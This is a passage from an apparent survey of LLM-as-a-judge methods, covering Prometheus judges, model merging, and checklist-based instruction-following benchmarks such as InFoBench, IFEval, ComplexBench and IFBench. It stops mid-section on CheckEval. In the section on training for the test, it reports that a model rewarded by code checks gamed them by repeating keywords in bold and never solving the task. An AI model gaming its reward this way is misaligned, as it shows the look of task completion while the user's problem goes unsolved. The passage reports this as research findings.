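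The 45 items also excluded code and mathematics, where Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is hard to beat. One of their examples shows how much this could matter. A chatbot had written a program that was meant to count how often a given word appears in a file but instead counted every word. GPT-4 identified the mistake, while Prometheus's feedback described the program as correct and efficient.

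Prometheus did much worse in a larger test. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) compared judges' grades with the students' grades from FLASK, using 2,000 judgments. The original Prometheus had a correlation of 0.449 with the students, almost the same as GPT-3.5's 0.450 and far below GPT-4's 0.679. FLASK's rubrics are broader than those in the 45-item study, which may have put Prometheus at a disadvantage. Still, I wouldn't rely on the smaller study as evidence that Prometheus had caught up with GPT-4.

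The annotators in that study also compared the judges' written feedback, preferring Prometheus's to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time and to GPT-3.5's 79.6%. Three people compared each pair of judges on 45 items, so the margin of error is at least eight points and the lead over GPT-4 is barely convincing. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mostly for being too general and Prometheus's mostly for being too critical.

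More detailed feedback isn't always more accurate. In one case, a man faces a pole in the morning and its shadow falls to his right. A chatbot answered that he was facing east. GPT-4's feedback gave the correct answer, south, but the annotators marked it down as too abstract. Prometheus's feedback was more detailed but gave the wrong answer, west.

### Agreement with GPT-4

Kim and colleagues also measured how closely each judge's scores matched GPT-4's. For Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, they wrote a separate rubric for each of the 80 prompts, as the group later did on a larger scale for BiGGen Bench. The table gives Pearson correlations:

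| Judge | New rubrics, same kind of data | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, no judge training | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on FLASK's 12 rubrics | 0.454 | 0.307 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4 | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

Training clearly helped, since Prometheus improved on the original Llama model everywhere. It also graded about as well with new rubrics (a correlation of 0.860) as with those from its training (0.861). Its correlation dropped when the instructions and responses changed too. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because the Feedback Collection's instructions are long and detailed, such as a city planner's request for help with traffic and pollution, while the other test sets contain short questions. GPT-4's high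 correlations with itself on those sets suggest that random variation in its scores isn't the main reason for the drop.

The second row shows a model that the researchers trained on 30,000 examples from FLASK, using only its 12 skill rubrics. It did worse than Prometheus on everything except FLASK's test prompts, where it did better. A developer with one fixed set of criteria might therefore get better results by training on those criteria than on a thousand others.

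The researchers then retrained the 7-billion-parameter version without some of its materials:

| Removed | Training rubrics | New rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer hurt the judge's performance most, as it had with GPT-4 in FLASK. On Vicuna Bench, removing the rubric hurt almost as much. Kim and colleagues think the reference answer helps because the judge can compare two texts instead of solving the task itself. Relying on reference answers makes the judge less independent of GPT-4 than it first appears, because GPT-4 wrote the ones for Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench. A developer who wants to avoid GPT-4 altogether has to get reference answers from somewhere else.

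### Training and testing on the same teacher

In the first column of the earlier table, Prometheus beats GPT-4, 0.860 to 0.743, at predicting the scores GPT-4 was aiming for when it wrote the responses. These are not scores GPT-4 gave as a judge. Prometheus had been trained on 100,000 examples of how GPT-4 writes when it aims for a particular score, such as a 2 or a 4, while GPT-4 judged the responses without that training. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on such data should do well on a similar test.

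The version without rubrics reached 0.745 on new rubrics even though it was not given the criterion, matching GPT-4's result with the rubric. Much of the intended score must therefore be predictable from the response's general quality or its similarity to the reference answer.

The other three test sets contain responses from real chatbots, so they avoid this problem. But a high correlation with GPT-4 would still only show that Prometheus imitates GPT-4 well. If GPT-4 is too generous to polite notices with the wrong day, a perfect imitation will be too, and its correlation with GPT-4 will be 1. Human grades are a better check, so the correlation with the FLASK students' grades matters more here than the others.

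### Merging two judges

The original Prometheus could only score one response at a time. Prometheus 2, by Kim and colleagues, can also compare two responses on a criterion the user chooses.

For the comparisons, they reused the Feedback Collection. Five responses to an instruction make ten pairs, and the response with the higher intended score is the better one. This gave 200,000 pairs, for which GPT-4 wrote new feedback on what the two responses had in common and how they differed. The researchers trained one copy of a model to score and another to compare, and then merged the two copies. In the simplest version, each parameter of the merged model is a weighted average:

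merged parameter = α × scoring judge's parameter + (1 − α) × comparing judge's parameter

If a parameter is 0.2 in the scoring judge and 0.6 in the comparing judge, and α is 0.5, its merged value is 0.4. The result is a single model of the original size. The released models use the variant of this formula that worked best in testing.

They made one version from Mistral 7B and a larger one from Mixtral 8x7B. These are the results for scoring, with a later version of GPT-4 as the standard in the first two columns:

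| Judge | GPT-4, Vicuna Bench | GPT-4, MT-Bench | People, FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 13B | 0.492 | 0.404 | 0.449 |
| Mistral 7B, no judge training | 0.486 | 0.284 | 0.377 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.666 | 0.548 | 0.545 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, no judge training | 0.566 | 0.551 | 0.420 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.685 | 0.665 | 0.555 |

The larger version closed almost half the gap between the first Prometheus and GPT-4 on the students' grades, and came close to Claude 3 Opus's 0.573. Some of the improvement came from better starting models. Even without judge training, Mixtral did better than the first Prometheus on Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench.

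Training improved pairwise comparison more on one test set than on another. The larger version agreed with people on 80.0% of pairs in the first set, compared with 73.5% for untrained Mixtral. On MT-Bench, it agreed on 72.0%, compared with 71.4% for untrained Mixtral and 79.9% for GPT-4. Both tests exclude ties.

Merging worked better than training one model on both tasks together. These are averages over three test sets for each task, using Mixtral:

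| Training | Scoring, correlation with GPT-4 | Comparing, agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| One task only | 0.625 | 75.4% |
| Both tasks together | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Two judges, merged | 0.670 | 79.2% |

The gain from merging seems to come from combining the two tasks, scoring and comparing, rather than from averaging out any two judges' errors. When pairs of Mistral judges trained on the same task with different random seeds were merged, they did slightly worse than a single judge. The researchers couldn't explain why combining tasks helps, but suggested that the two are similar enough to merge and different enough to help each other. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, though, the merged Mistral judge got 74.7% of pairs right, while the one trained on both tasks together got 80.1%.

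Prometheus 2 still works in only two formats. Kim and colleagues list ten-point scales and checklists among the things it can't do, whereas a developer can get both from GPT-4 by changing the prompt. In an *AgentJudgeBench* test with four criteria, Prometheus 2 needed a separate call for each criterion, while the other judges scored all four together.

### Are trained judges only classifiers?

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, argued that judge training turns a general language model into a classifier for one task. They tested four trained judges on each other's test sets. Besides PandaLM and the first Prometheus, these were JudgeLM, which learned from GPT-4's verdicts on pairs, and Auto-J, which can score or compare. The first three columns give the percentage of pairs judged correctly, and the last gives the correlation with the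 intended scores for new rubrics:

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.384 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.386 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.591 |
| Prometheus 13B | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.869 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.743 |

Prometheus scored the two responses separately here, and the one with the higher score counted as its choice. When Huang and colleagues asked it to compare the responses directly, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test fell to 24.6%. This is strong evidence that a judge can't simply switch between scoring and comparing, but weaker evidence that its skill won't carry over to other tests in the same format, since Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

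The misleading pairs in LLMBar were harder still. The four trained judges all did worse than guessing on each of the four misleading subsets, scoring 16.5% to 46.8%, while GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%. LLMBar leaves out many pairs that ChatGPT-based judges got right, so it may be especially hard for judges that learned from OpenAI's models. Even so, the trained judges clearly tended to choose a polished answer over one that followed the instruction.

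Huang and colleagues' best evidence for the classifier argument is an experiment with DeBERTa, a model about a twentieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter judge. DeBERTa can't write feedback, so they trained it on the Feedback Collection to output only a score. It reached 0.813 on new rubrics, not far below Prometheus's 0.869. Its scores correlated at 0.954 with those of a full language model trained on the same data, but at only 0.623 with GPT-4's. Two very different models had learned to score in nearly the same way, which differed from GPT-4's.

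Prometheus seems to use the rubric when it comes in a familiar form, though less than its purpose requires. Huang and colleagues asked the smaller Prometheus model to detect false statements and toxic messages, and it was slightly less accurate on all four test sets with a prompt adapted to the task than with its original prompt. They concluded that it had lost its general ability to follow instructions. I think that goes a little too far, because removing rubrics from Prometheus's training lowered its scores on new rubrics and on Vicuna Bench.

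*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested the same ability more directly by reversing the meaning of criteria for medical conversations while leaving the conversations and responses unchanged. A judge that follows the criterion should reverse its verdict, but the judge tested did so for only 16.8% of responses by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those by a Llama model. Mistral 7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but the researchers checked them by hand and the shortfall is very large.

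Huang and colleagues still saw a use for trained judges. They estimated a judge's uncertainty from the probabilities of the words it generated, adjusted for the uncertainty of its base model, and sent the least certain half of the cases to GPT-4. This raised JudgeLM's average across four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, at about half the cost of using GPT-4 alone, which averaged 78.9%.

### Trained judges in 2025 and 2026

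Newer results partly support Huang and colleagues. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges to use rubrics for scoring, comparing and yes-or-no verdicts. The 14,000 training examples came from a pool of 45 datasets, including the Feedback Collection. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations, and the researchers discarded any example in which its score differed from the one already in the dataset. R3 therefore depends less on a single teacher's opinion than Prometheus did.

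The table compares R3 with Prometheus 2 and with models that had no judge training. The first test comes from the Feedback Collection and uses Kendall's tau, while the other two give the percentage of response pairs judged correctly:

| Judge | Feedback Collection test | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.79 | 71.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no judge training | 0.66 | 74.1 | 58.9 |
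| Qwen2.5 7B with R3 training | 0.70 | 85.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, no judge training | 0.67 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3 14B with R3 training | 0.72 | 89.6 | 84.0 |

Prometheus 2 was best on its own kind of data and worst on the other two tests, where some of its weakness comes from being built on an older model. R3's training helped the weaker Qwen model a lot on both sets of pairs and the stronger one much less, so judge training doesn't have to make a model worse at unfamiliar tests. When Anugraha and colleagues removed the rubrics from a similar 14-billion-parameter judge's training, its RM-Bench accuracy fell from 83.5% to 76.3%, which suggests the rubrics helped.

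But the training made Qwen3 4B less accurate at deciding whether a news summary was faithful to its article. Its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 66.7%, and the two larger Qwen3 models also got worse.

Other comparisons suggest that a recent general model is often the better choice. *M-Prometheus* (2025), which trained judges for many languages, found that Qwen2.5 models without judge training beat most specialized judges on general tests. The Qwen2.5 models did worse at judging literary translation, where the multilingual training helped considerably. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) included Prometheus 2 in its experiments and concluded that most specialized judges are too limited for general use.

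Some researchers now build narrow classifiers on purpose. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) left a 1.7-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. The classifier estimated whether a response met one criterion. On science questions, it had an F1 of 0.835 out of 1, compared with 0.443 for the model's written verdicts. The activations evidently contained information about quality that the written verdicts didn't reliably reflect.

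Xie and colleagues then used such a classifier to reward another model during training, and that model's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts, the score reached only 0.594, and judging took more than ten times as long. Labeling the classifier's data cost about $2.43.

The evaluation is still circular, because GPT-4o both labeled the classifier's training data and graded the final model. But members of the research team compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the trained model's answer in 72. The classifier also worked on a new subject, though less well. A version trained on science had an F1 of 0.718 on medical criteria, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medicine.

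*RubriX* (2026) applies a similar approach to rubrics with several levels. Its judge writes no feedback and computes a probability for every level in one pass. With at most 25 training examples per criterion, it chose exactly the right level for 75.4% of responses under new rubrics from the same sources, compared with 57.1% for Jev, a rival judge, and 49.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training took 2.8 hours on a single graphics processor. RubriX still trails Jev on unfamiliar styles of rubric, and its developers plan to test whether a larger model would close the gap.

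## How is an instruction turned into yes-or-no questions?

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists the separate requirements in each instruction and turns each one into a yes-or-no question. A response's score is the share of questions answered yes. The judge therefore doesn't have to decide whether a fault deserves a 3 or a 4, as they would even with a good rubric. People agreed with each other more when they graded this way, and GPT-4 answered most of the questions as experts did. But the score also depends on how researchers count the answers, and later benchmarks have counted them in several different ways.

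### Eight questions about hotel reviews

InFoBench contains 500 instructions and 2,250 questions. About half of the instructions form the Easy Set, which comes from an existing collection. Instructions in this set average 18 words and 2.7 questions each. One is to create a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews. Its three questions are whether the text is a questionnaire, whether it is meant for hotel guests, and whether it would help them write reviews.

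For the Hard Set, experts wrote 248 new instructions on subjects from physics to event planning, with an average of 59 words and 6.3 questions. One asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews by different customers, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its questions, slightly shortened, are:

1. Does the text include hotel reviews?
2. Are there exactly 10, from 10 different customers?
3. Is each review one sentence long?
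4. Are 5 positive and 5 negative?
5. Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number?
6. Does a summary follow the reviews?
7. Is the summary two sentences long?
8. Does it capture the overall sentiment and key points?

One expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and another checked that the instruction sounded natural and that each question covered a single, clear requirement.

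Graders have to be strict. If one of the ten reviews has two sentences, the answer to question 3 is no. If the response has no summary, questions 7 and 8 also get a no, because there is nothing to check.

The experts also labeled each question with one or more of five types of requirement:

- content: the topics or details to cover
- linguistic: grammar, vocabulary or dialect, such as Victorian English
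- style: the tone or the audience
- format: the form of the text, such as a sonnet or a bulleted list
- number: quantities, such as 500 words or three arguments

With these labels, a developer can see what kind of requirement a model tends to miss. The six models in the main test all did best on content and style and worst on number and linguistic requirements. The weakness with numbers would have been hard to detect with the Easy Set alone, since only 8 of its 690 questions involve a number, compared with 411 of 1,560 in the Hard Set.

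### Counting the answers

Qin and colleagues call their score the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio:

ratio = requirements met / all requirements, over the whole set of instructions

Suppose a chatbot's questionnaire meets all three of its requirements. Its hotel reviews meet six of eight, because one review has two sentences and the summary has three. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine these results:

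| What counts equally | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every requirement (InFoBench) | (3 + 6) / (3 + 8) | 0.82 |
| Every instruction | (3/3 + 6/8) / 2 | 0.875 |
| Every instruction, but only if the response meets all its requirements | (1 + 0) / 2 | 0.50 |

With InFoBench's ratio, the hotel reviews account for 8/11 of the score, or 73%, because that instruction has more questions. This makes sense if a developer cares most about long, detailed requests, but it gives question writers some influence over the result. An expert who split question 5 into one question about the word "CUSTOMER" and another about the number would give the instruction still more weight. Questions that almost any response would pass, such as the first one, also raise the score.

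The weighting affects the ranking because the Hard Set has half of the instructions but 69% of the questions. Claude 2.1 scored 82.9% on the Easy Set and 87.9% on the Hard Set, and ranked third of the six models overall. If each set had counted for half of the score, it would have ranked fifth.

### Agreement between experts

To test whether the questions made grading more reliable, Qin and colleagues asked three experts in language processing to grade five models' responses to 50 instructions, 25 from each set. The experts first gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, then answered its yes-or-no questions.

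Overall scores and shares of yes answers are on different scales, so the researchers converted both into comparisons. For each pair of responses to the same instruction, an expert's grades imply that the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. The table shows how far the three experts agreed on these verdicts, using a version of kappa for more than two raters:

| | Easy Set | Hard Set | Overall |
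|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.241 | 0.302 | 0.284 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.532 |

Agreement improved from fair to moderate. In Qin and colleagues' figures, the gain was larger on the Easy Set (0.296) than on the Hard Set (0.191), although they say the benefit was greatest on the Hard Set.

The researchers always had the experts give the overall scores first, so that the questions wouldn't influence those scores. But this meant the experts had already read and graded every response before they answered the questions, and a second look alone might have made their grades more consistent. Reversing the order for half of the instructions would have shown how much this mattered.

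The result also applies only to human graders. GPT-4 graded the same responses using only the yes-or-no questions, so the experiment can't show whether a judge model grades better with the questions than with an overall score. Later benchmarks made that comparison.

### GPT-4 as the grader

Qin and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace the experts. They gave it the response, any text that the instruction referred to, and one question at a time, keeping its earlier answers in the conversation. This worked better than asking all the questions at once or each one separately. They left the instruction itself out of the prompt because the questions were supposed to cover everything in it.

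The researchers compared GPT-4 with crowdworkers, taking the majority answer of the three experts as correct:

| Grader | Cost | Time | Correct answers | Pairs of responses in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | $1,416.00 | 24 hours | 100% by definition | 0% by definition |
| Three crowdworkers per task | $187.50 | 36 hours | 84% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4 | $19.40 | 1 hour | 89% | 3.0% |

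GPT-4 was clearly the better choice of the two and cost about a tenth as much. But most of the correct answers were probably yes, which makes its 89% less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4 answered yes to between 78% and 89% of the questions when it graded the six models in the main test, so a grader that always answered yes might also have done fairly well.

Small errors also add up when a developer compares two responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on which response was better, or that the two were tied, in only 59.0% of pairs. In most of its mistakes, it either preferred one response when the experts had rated them as tied or rated them as tied when the experts had preferred one.

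Some of GPT-4's wrong answers were surprisingly basic. One instruction asked for a string of exactly 20 characters. The string in the response was labeled as 20 characters long but had only 17, and GPT-4 accepted it. Another response repeated a request for an eviction notice instead of providing one, but GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether the notice included the tenant's name. It also judged that a list of first-date ideas suited different budgets, although the list gave no estimated costs.

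The scores also depend on the version of the judge. A newer GPT-4 scored all six models 3.9 to 6.0 percentage points lower. The ranking stayed the same, but a developer who switched judges between two tests could mistake the lower score for a decline in the chatbot.

### Checks that a program can run

A program can count 20 characters without error. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced IFEval, a benchmark that uses only requirements a program can check. The 25 kinds of requirement include a minimum number of words, a required keyword, a ban on commas, and an answer entirely in capital letters. Each of the benchmark's 541 prompts combines an ordinary task with one or more of these requirements.

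Even a simple check can fail a response that follows the instruction. If the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the chatbot puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks prevent an exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a loose score as well as a strict one. For the loose score, the program also tries removing the formatting marks, the first line, the last line, and every combination of these. This gives eight versions, including the original, and the response passes if any of them does. An opening like "Sure, here it is:" then no longer causes a failure, but a response that is too long can also pass, because removing a line may bring it under the limit.

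On the strict measure, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the individual requirements in November 2023 and met every requirement in 76.9% of prompts. On the loose measure, these figures were 85.4% and 79.3%. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, met every requirement in 43.1% of prompts on the strict measure.

IFEval takes little compute, scores the same response identically every time, and has no judge whose preferences could affect the result. But it doesn't measure how good a response is. For the landlord's notice, a program could count the words and look for "Tuesday". A notice of the right length that wrongly said "the water will be off on Thursday instead of Tuesday" would pass both checks.

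### Adding one requirement at a time

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests how many requirements a model can handle at once. It starts with a simple request and adds one requirement at each of five levels. For example, "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. FollowBench has 820 instructions, and programs grade the ones that have fixed answers.

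For the rest, GPT-4 had to identify the requirements itself, without prepared questions. The prompt showed it every version of the instruction, from the simplest to the final one. GPT-4 then listed what each step had added and answered yes or no for each addition.

Jiang and colleagues checked this on 100 responses, with the majority view of three experts on whether each response met all its requirements as the correct answer:

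| What GPT-4 did | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Checked each requirement, with every version of the instruction shown | 88% |
| Checked each requirement, with only the final instruction shown | 79% |
| Gave an overall score from 0 to 10, with anything above 5 counting as a pass | 67% |

The last row is an unfair test of overall scoring. A response can deserve a 7 for general quality and still miss a requirement, and a higher cutoff might have worked better. The gap between the first two rows is more useful, because it suggests that judges have some trouble working out what the requirements are, a step that prepared questions remove.

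GPT-4 was also the best of the 13 models tested. It succeeded on 84.7% of instructions with one requirement. On instructions with five, it met 72.3% of the individual requirements and met all five 61.9% of the time. If it had met each requirement independently with a probability of 72.3%, it would have met all five only about 20% of the time, so its failures must have been concentrated in a minority of responses.

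GPT-4 passed an average of 3.3 levels before its first failure. Jiang and colleagues treat this as roughly the upper limit of its ability, but the limit isn't firm, because after GPT-4 failed one level, it failed all the later ones only 42.2% of the time.

### When one answer depends on another

In FollowBench, all the requirements apply at once. Real instructions may also ask for several tasks in order, or for different things depending on a condition. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComplexBench to test how well models follow such instructions. It has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes-or-no questions.

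One instruction asks for a description of the *Mona Lisa* in at most 100 words, followed by a second part that depends on the painting. If there is an animal in it, the second part should describe the animal in Chinese. Otherwise, it should cover the year of the painting, its background and its impact, in that order. These are the questions in shortened form:

| Question | Depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the response first describe the painting? | none |
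| 2. Is the description accurate? | none |
| 3. Is it under 100 words? | none |
| 4. Does the response recognize that there is no animal? | 1 |
| 5. Does the second part begin with the year? | 1, 4 |
| 6. Is the year correct? | 1, 4 |
| 7. Does the background come next? | 1, 4, 5 |
| 8. Is the background accurate? | 1, 4, 5 |
| 9. Does a summary of the impact come last? | 1, 4, 5, 7 |
| 10. Is the summary accurate? | 1, 4, 5, 7 |

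If the answer to a question is no, every question that depends on it also counts as a no. A response that finds an animal in the *Mona Lisa* can therefore score at most three out of ten. That seems reasonable, since the rest of the response answers the wrong request.

The dependency rule can be harsh when tasks come in a fixed order. If the only "no" is for question 5, because the second part opens with a remark about Leonardo before giving the year, a simple count gives 9/10. The dependency rule also cancels questions 7 to 10, which leaves 5/10, although most readers would hardly mind the remark. A judge's mistake on question 5 would lower the score by the same amount.

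Even so, the rule brought the scores closer to people's opinions. Wen and colleagues had people compare 500 pairs of responses and converted GPT-4's grades into the same kind of verdict:

| Grading method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Questions with the dependency rule | 61.4% |
| Questions without it | 57.4% |
| One overall score from 1 to 10 | 51.2% |

This comparison, which InFoBench lacked, has the same judge use either questions or an overall score. Using questions alone raised the number of pairs judged correctly by 31, and adding the dependency rule raised it by another 20, both modest gains.

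ComplexBench also combines a judge with code. When a question is about something like length or keywords, the judge finds the relevant part of the response and a program checks it. On these questions, agreement with people was 95.4% with the program and 82.0% with the judge alone. Only 17% of the questions were of this kind, so overall agreement rose only from 85.6% to 87.8%.

A model can also pass a test of a conditional instruction by luck. One that always follows the second option would handle the *Mona Lisa* correctly without checking for animals. Wen and colleagues therefore also tried the same instruction with a painting of a galloping horse. They grouped such versions together and gave credit only if the model handled every version in a group perfectly. When the instructions had conditions within conditions, GPT-4 passed 14.9% of the groups.

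### Vague questions and missing ones

A yes-or-no question can be as subjective as a score. Two reasonable people may disagree about whether a questionnaire is "helpful", whether a title is "appealing", or whether 280 words is "around 250". Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the Easy Set has many such questions. For about 30% to 40% of the questions in their human test, one of the three experts disagreed with the other two on at least two of the five responses. The researchers excluded these questions when they analyzed GPT-4's errors because it was unclear whether GPT-4 was wrong.

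InFoBench also doesn't systematically test whether a response is true or harmful. A list of three arguments for renewable energy can get a yes on every question even if all three rest on invented figures. A chatbot that writes a convincing phishing email on request meets every requirement, and one that refuses meets none. Questions can test accuracy, as four of the ten for the *Mona Lisa* do, but the judge then has to know the facts.

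*IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out another gap. IFEval and its successors measure whether a model meets requirements, but not what it does when instructions from sources with different authority conflict. For example, a company may tell its chatbot never to discuss prices, and a user may then ask for a price.

### Essential and optional requirements

The landlord's checklist gave the same score, three out of four, to a notice with the wrong day and to a usable notice of 53 words. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CFBench*, addressed this problem by marking each requirement as primary or secondary. Their benchmark has 1,000 instructions in Chinese, each with its own checklist. A response fails if it misses any primary requirement. Otherwise, its score is

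score = 0.5 + 0.5 × share of secondary requirements met

and it passes if the score is above 0.8. The researchers based this threshold on feedback from users about what they would tolerate.

Suppose the landlord's developer makes the day primary and the other three requirements secondary. The notice with the wrong day now fails. The 53-word notice meets two of the three secondary requirements and passes with 0.83. But if the developer reasonably decides that the hours are primary too, the same 53-word notice meets only one of the two remaining secondary requirements, scores 0.75 and fails. The threshold works less well for short checklists.

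In a check on 100 samples, GPT-4o's pass-or-fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.77 with experts, which is substantial agreement. The table shows how the method of counting affects the scores of three models:

| Model | Requirements met | Instructions met in full | Instructions passed with priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% | 69.9% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.0% | 64.8% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 65.3% | 73.5% |

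DeepSeek-R1 leads on every measure, but the other two models rank differently depending on the measure. A model that meets nine out of ten requirements overall still misses at least one in almost a third of its responses.

### Training for the test

By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models too narrowly on IFEval's 25 kinds of requirement. They built IFBench, which has 58 new kinds that a program can also check, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. Some of the new requirements are harder as well as unfamiliar, so the gap between the two benchmarks probably overstates the effect of narrow training.

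They also trained models on a separate set of requirements, rewarding them for each requirement that a program found they had met. This raised one small model's score on IFEval from 81.1% to 92.2% and on IFBench from 25.5% to 44.6%. But its win rate on AlpacaEval, which measures overall preference, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

In one failure, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, and required a long answer with certain keywords and highlighted sections. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never attempted the problem.

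Pyatkin and colleagues then added a second reward from a model trained to predict which responses people prefer. A response that met requirements now gained points if this model rated it well and lost points if it didn't. The AlpacaEval win rate recovered to 31.6%, but the IFBench score was only 30%, so most of the improvement on unfamiliar requirements had disappeared.

Judge models remain useful in this kind of training because code can't check everything. *VerIF* (2025) used both code and a judge to reward a model. Without the judge, the share of CFBench instructions that the trained model met in full fell from 72% to 59%. Without the code, its IFEval score fell from 84.5% to 76.2%, while its CFBench score hardly changed. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) tested its models on IFEval and IFBench, and added FollowBench, with GPT-4o-mini as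 the judge, for requirements that code can't check.

IFBench didn't stay difficult for long. Grok 4.3 has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, at 83.3%, and two other models scored 82.9%.

### Requirements inside requirements

Newer tests are harder partly because their requirements apply to particular parts of a response. In *IFHierBench*, Mao and Chen (2026) give the example of a financial report whose executive summary must contain a "Highlights" section that mentions "YoY" (year over year). A simple check for "YoY" would pass a report that used the term elsewhere and had no executive summary.

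IFHierBench has 600 prompts with up to three levels of nesting. For each requirement, a program first finds the section where it applies. If that section is missing or unreadable, every requirement inside it fails too, much as in ComplexBench. The design reflects how developers write prompts: of 606 real prompts that specified a structured format, 68% had at least one level of nesting.

The table gives the percentage of prompts that three models met in full, and the percentage of single requirements that they met:

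| Model and measure | No nesting | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole prompts | 86.7 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, single requirements | 95.2 | 59.8 | 59.7 | 66.9 | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, whole prompts | 78.7 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 42.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, single requirements | 93.0 | 60.3 | 56.7 | 61.1 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, whole prompts | 74.7 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 33.2 |
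| Gemini 3 Flash, single requirements | 80.4 | 43.9 | 20.5 | 7.9 | 24.1 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the best of the seven models tested, but both did much worse with any nesting. Deeper nesting seems to have hurt them less. Beyond the first level, they met about the same share of individual requirements, so their scores for whole prompts may have fallen mostly because the lists of requirements got longer.

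Strangely, Gemini 3 Flash met a smaller share of single requirements than of whole prompts overall. Mao and Chen explain that when it failed, it tended to get the outer structure wrong, which failed everything inside. This explains its very low scores for single requirements on deeply nested prompts, but at every level of nesting it still met a larger share of single requirements than of whole prompts. The order reverses only in the overall figures, where prompts with more requirements count for more, as they do in InFoBench's ratio.

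## Can models write the checklists, and do the checklists help?

Experts wrote InFoBench's questions, so a developer who wants to use the method on new prompts needs experts again, which isn't practical for thousands of user requests. For FLASK-Hard, a model drafted subquestions for 89 prompts and people filtered them. Four methods first released in 2024 had models do more of the writing. CheckEval has a model expand a short list of questions that people wrote. For WildBench and BiGGen Bench, models drafted many or all of the criteria and people reviewed them. TICK has a model write the checklists on its own.

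The methods also differ in how they use the criteria. CheckEval and TICK replace the overall score with a count of the questions answered yes. WildBench and BiGGen Bench give the judge the criteria but still have it return an overall verdict.

| Method | Who writes the criteria | What they are written for | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | People, then GPT-4o | A whole dataset | Share of yes answers |
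| WildBench | Two models, reviewed by people | One prompt | Judge's overall verdict |
| BiGGen Bench | People and GPT-4, reviewed by people | One prompt | Judge's score from 1 to 5 |
| TICK | A model | One prompt | Share of yes answers |

The landlord's notice with the wrong day passed three of its four checklist questions, so counting passes gives it 75%. A judge that uses the same checklist to reach an overall verdict can decide that the wrong day makes the notice useless and give it 2 out of 10. But the judge can also give too much credit for the polite tone, and the developer can't trace the score back to particular answers.

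### CheckEval

CheckEval produces one checklist for each criterion, such as fluency, and uses it for every text in a dataset:

1. People divide the criterion into narrower parts. For the fluency of summaries, these include grammar, formatting and readability.
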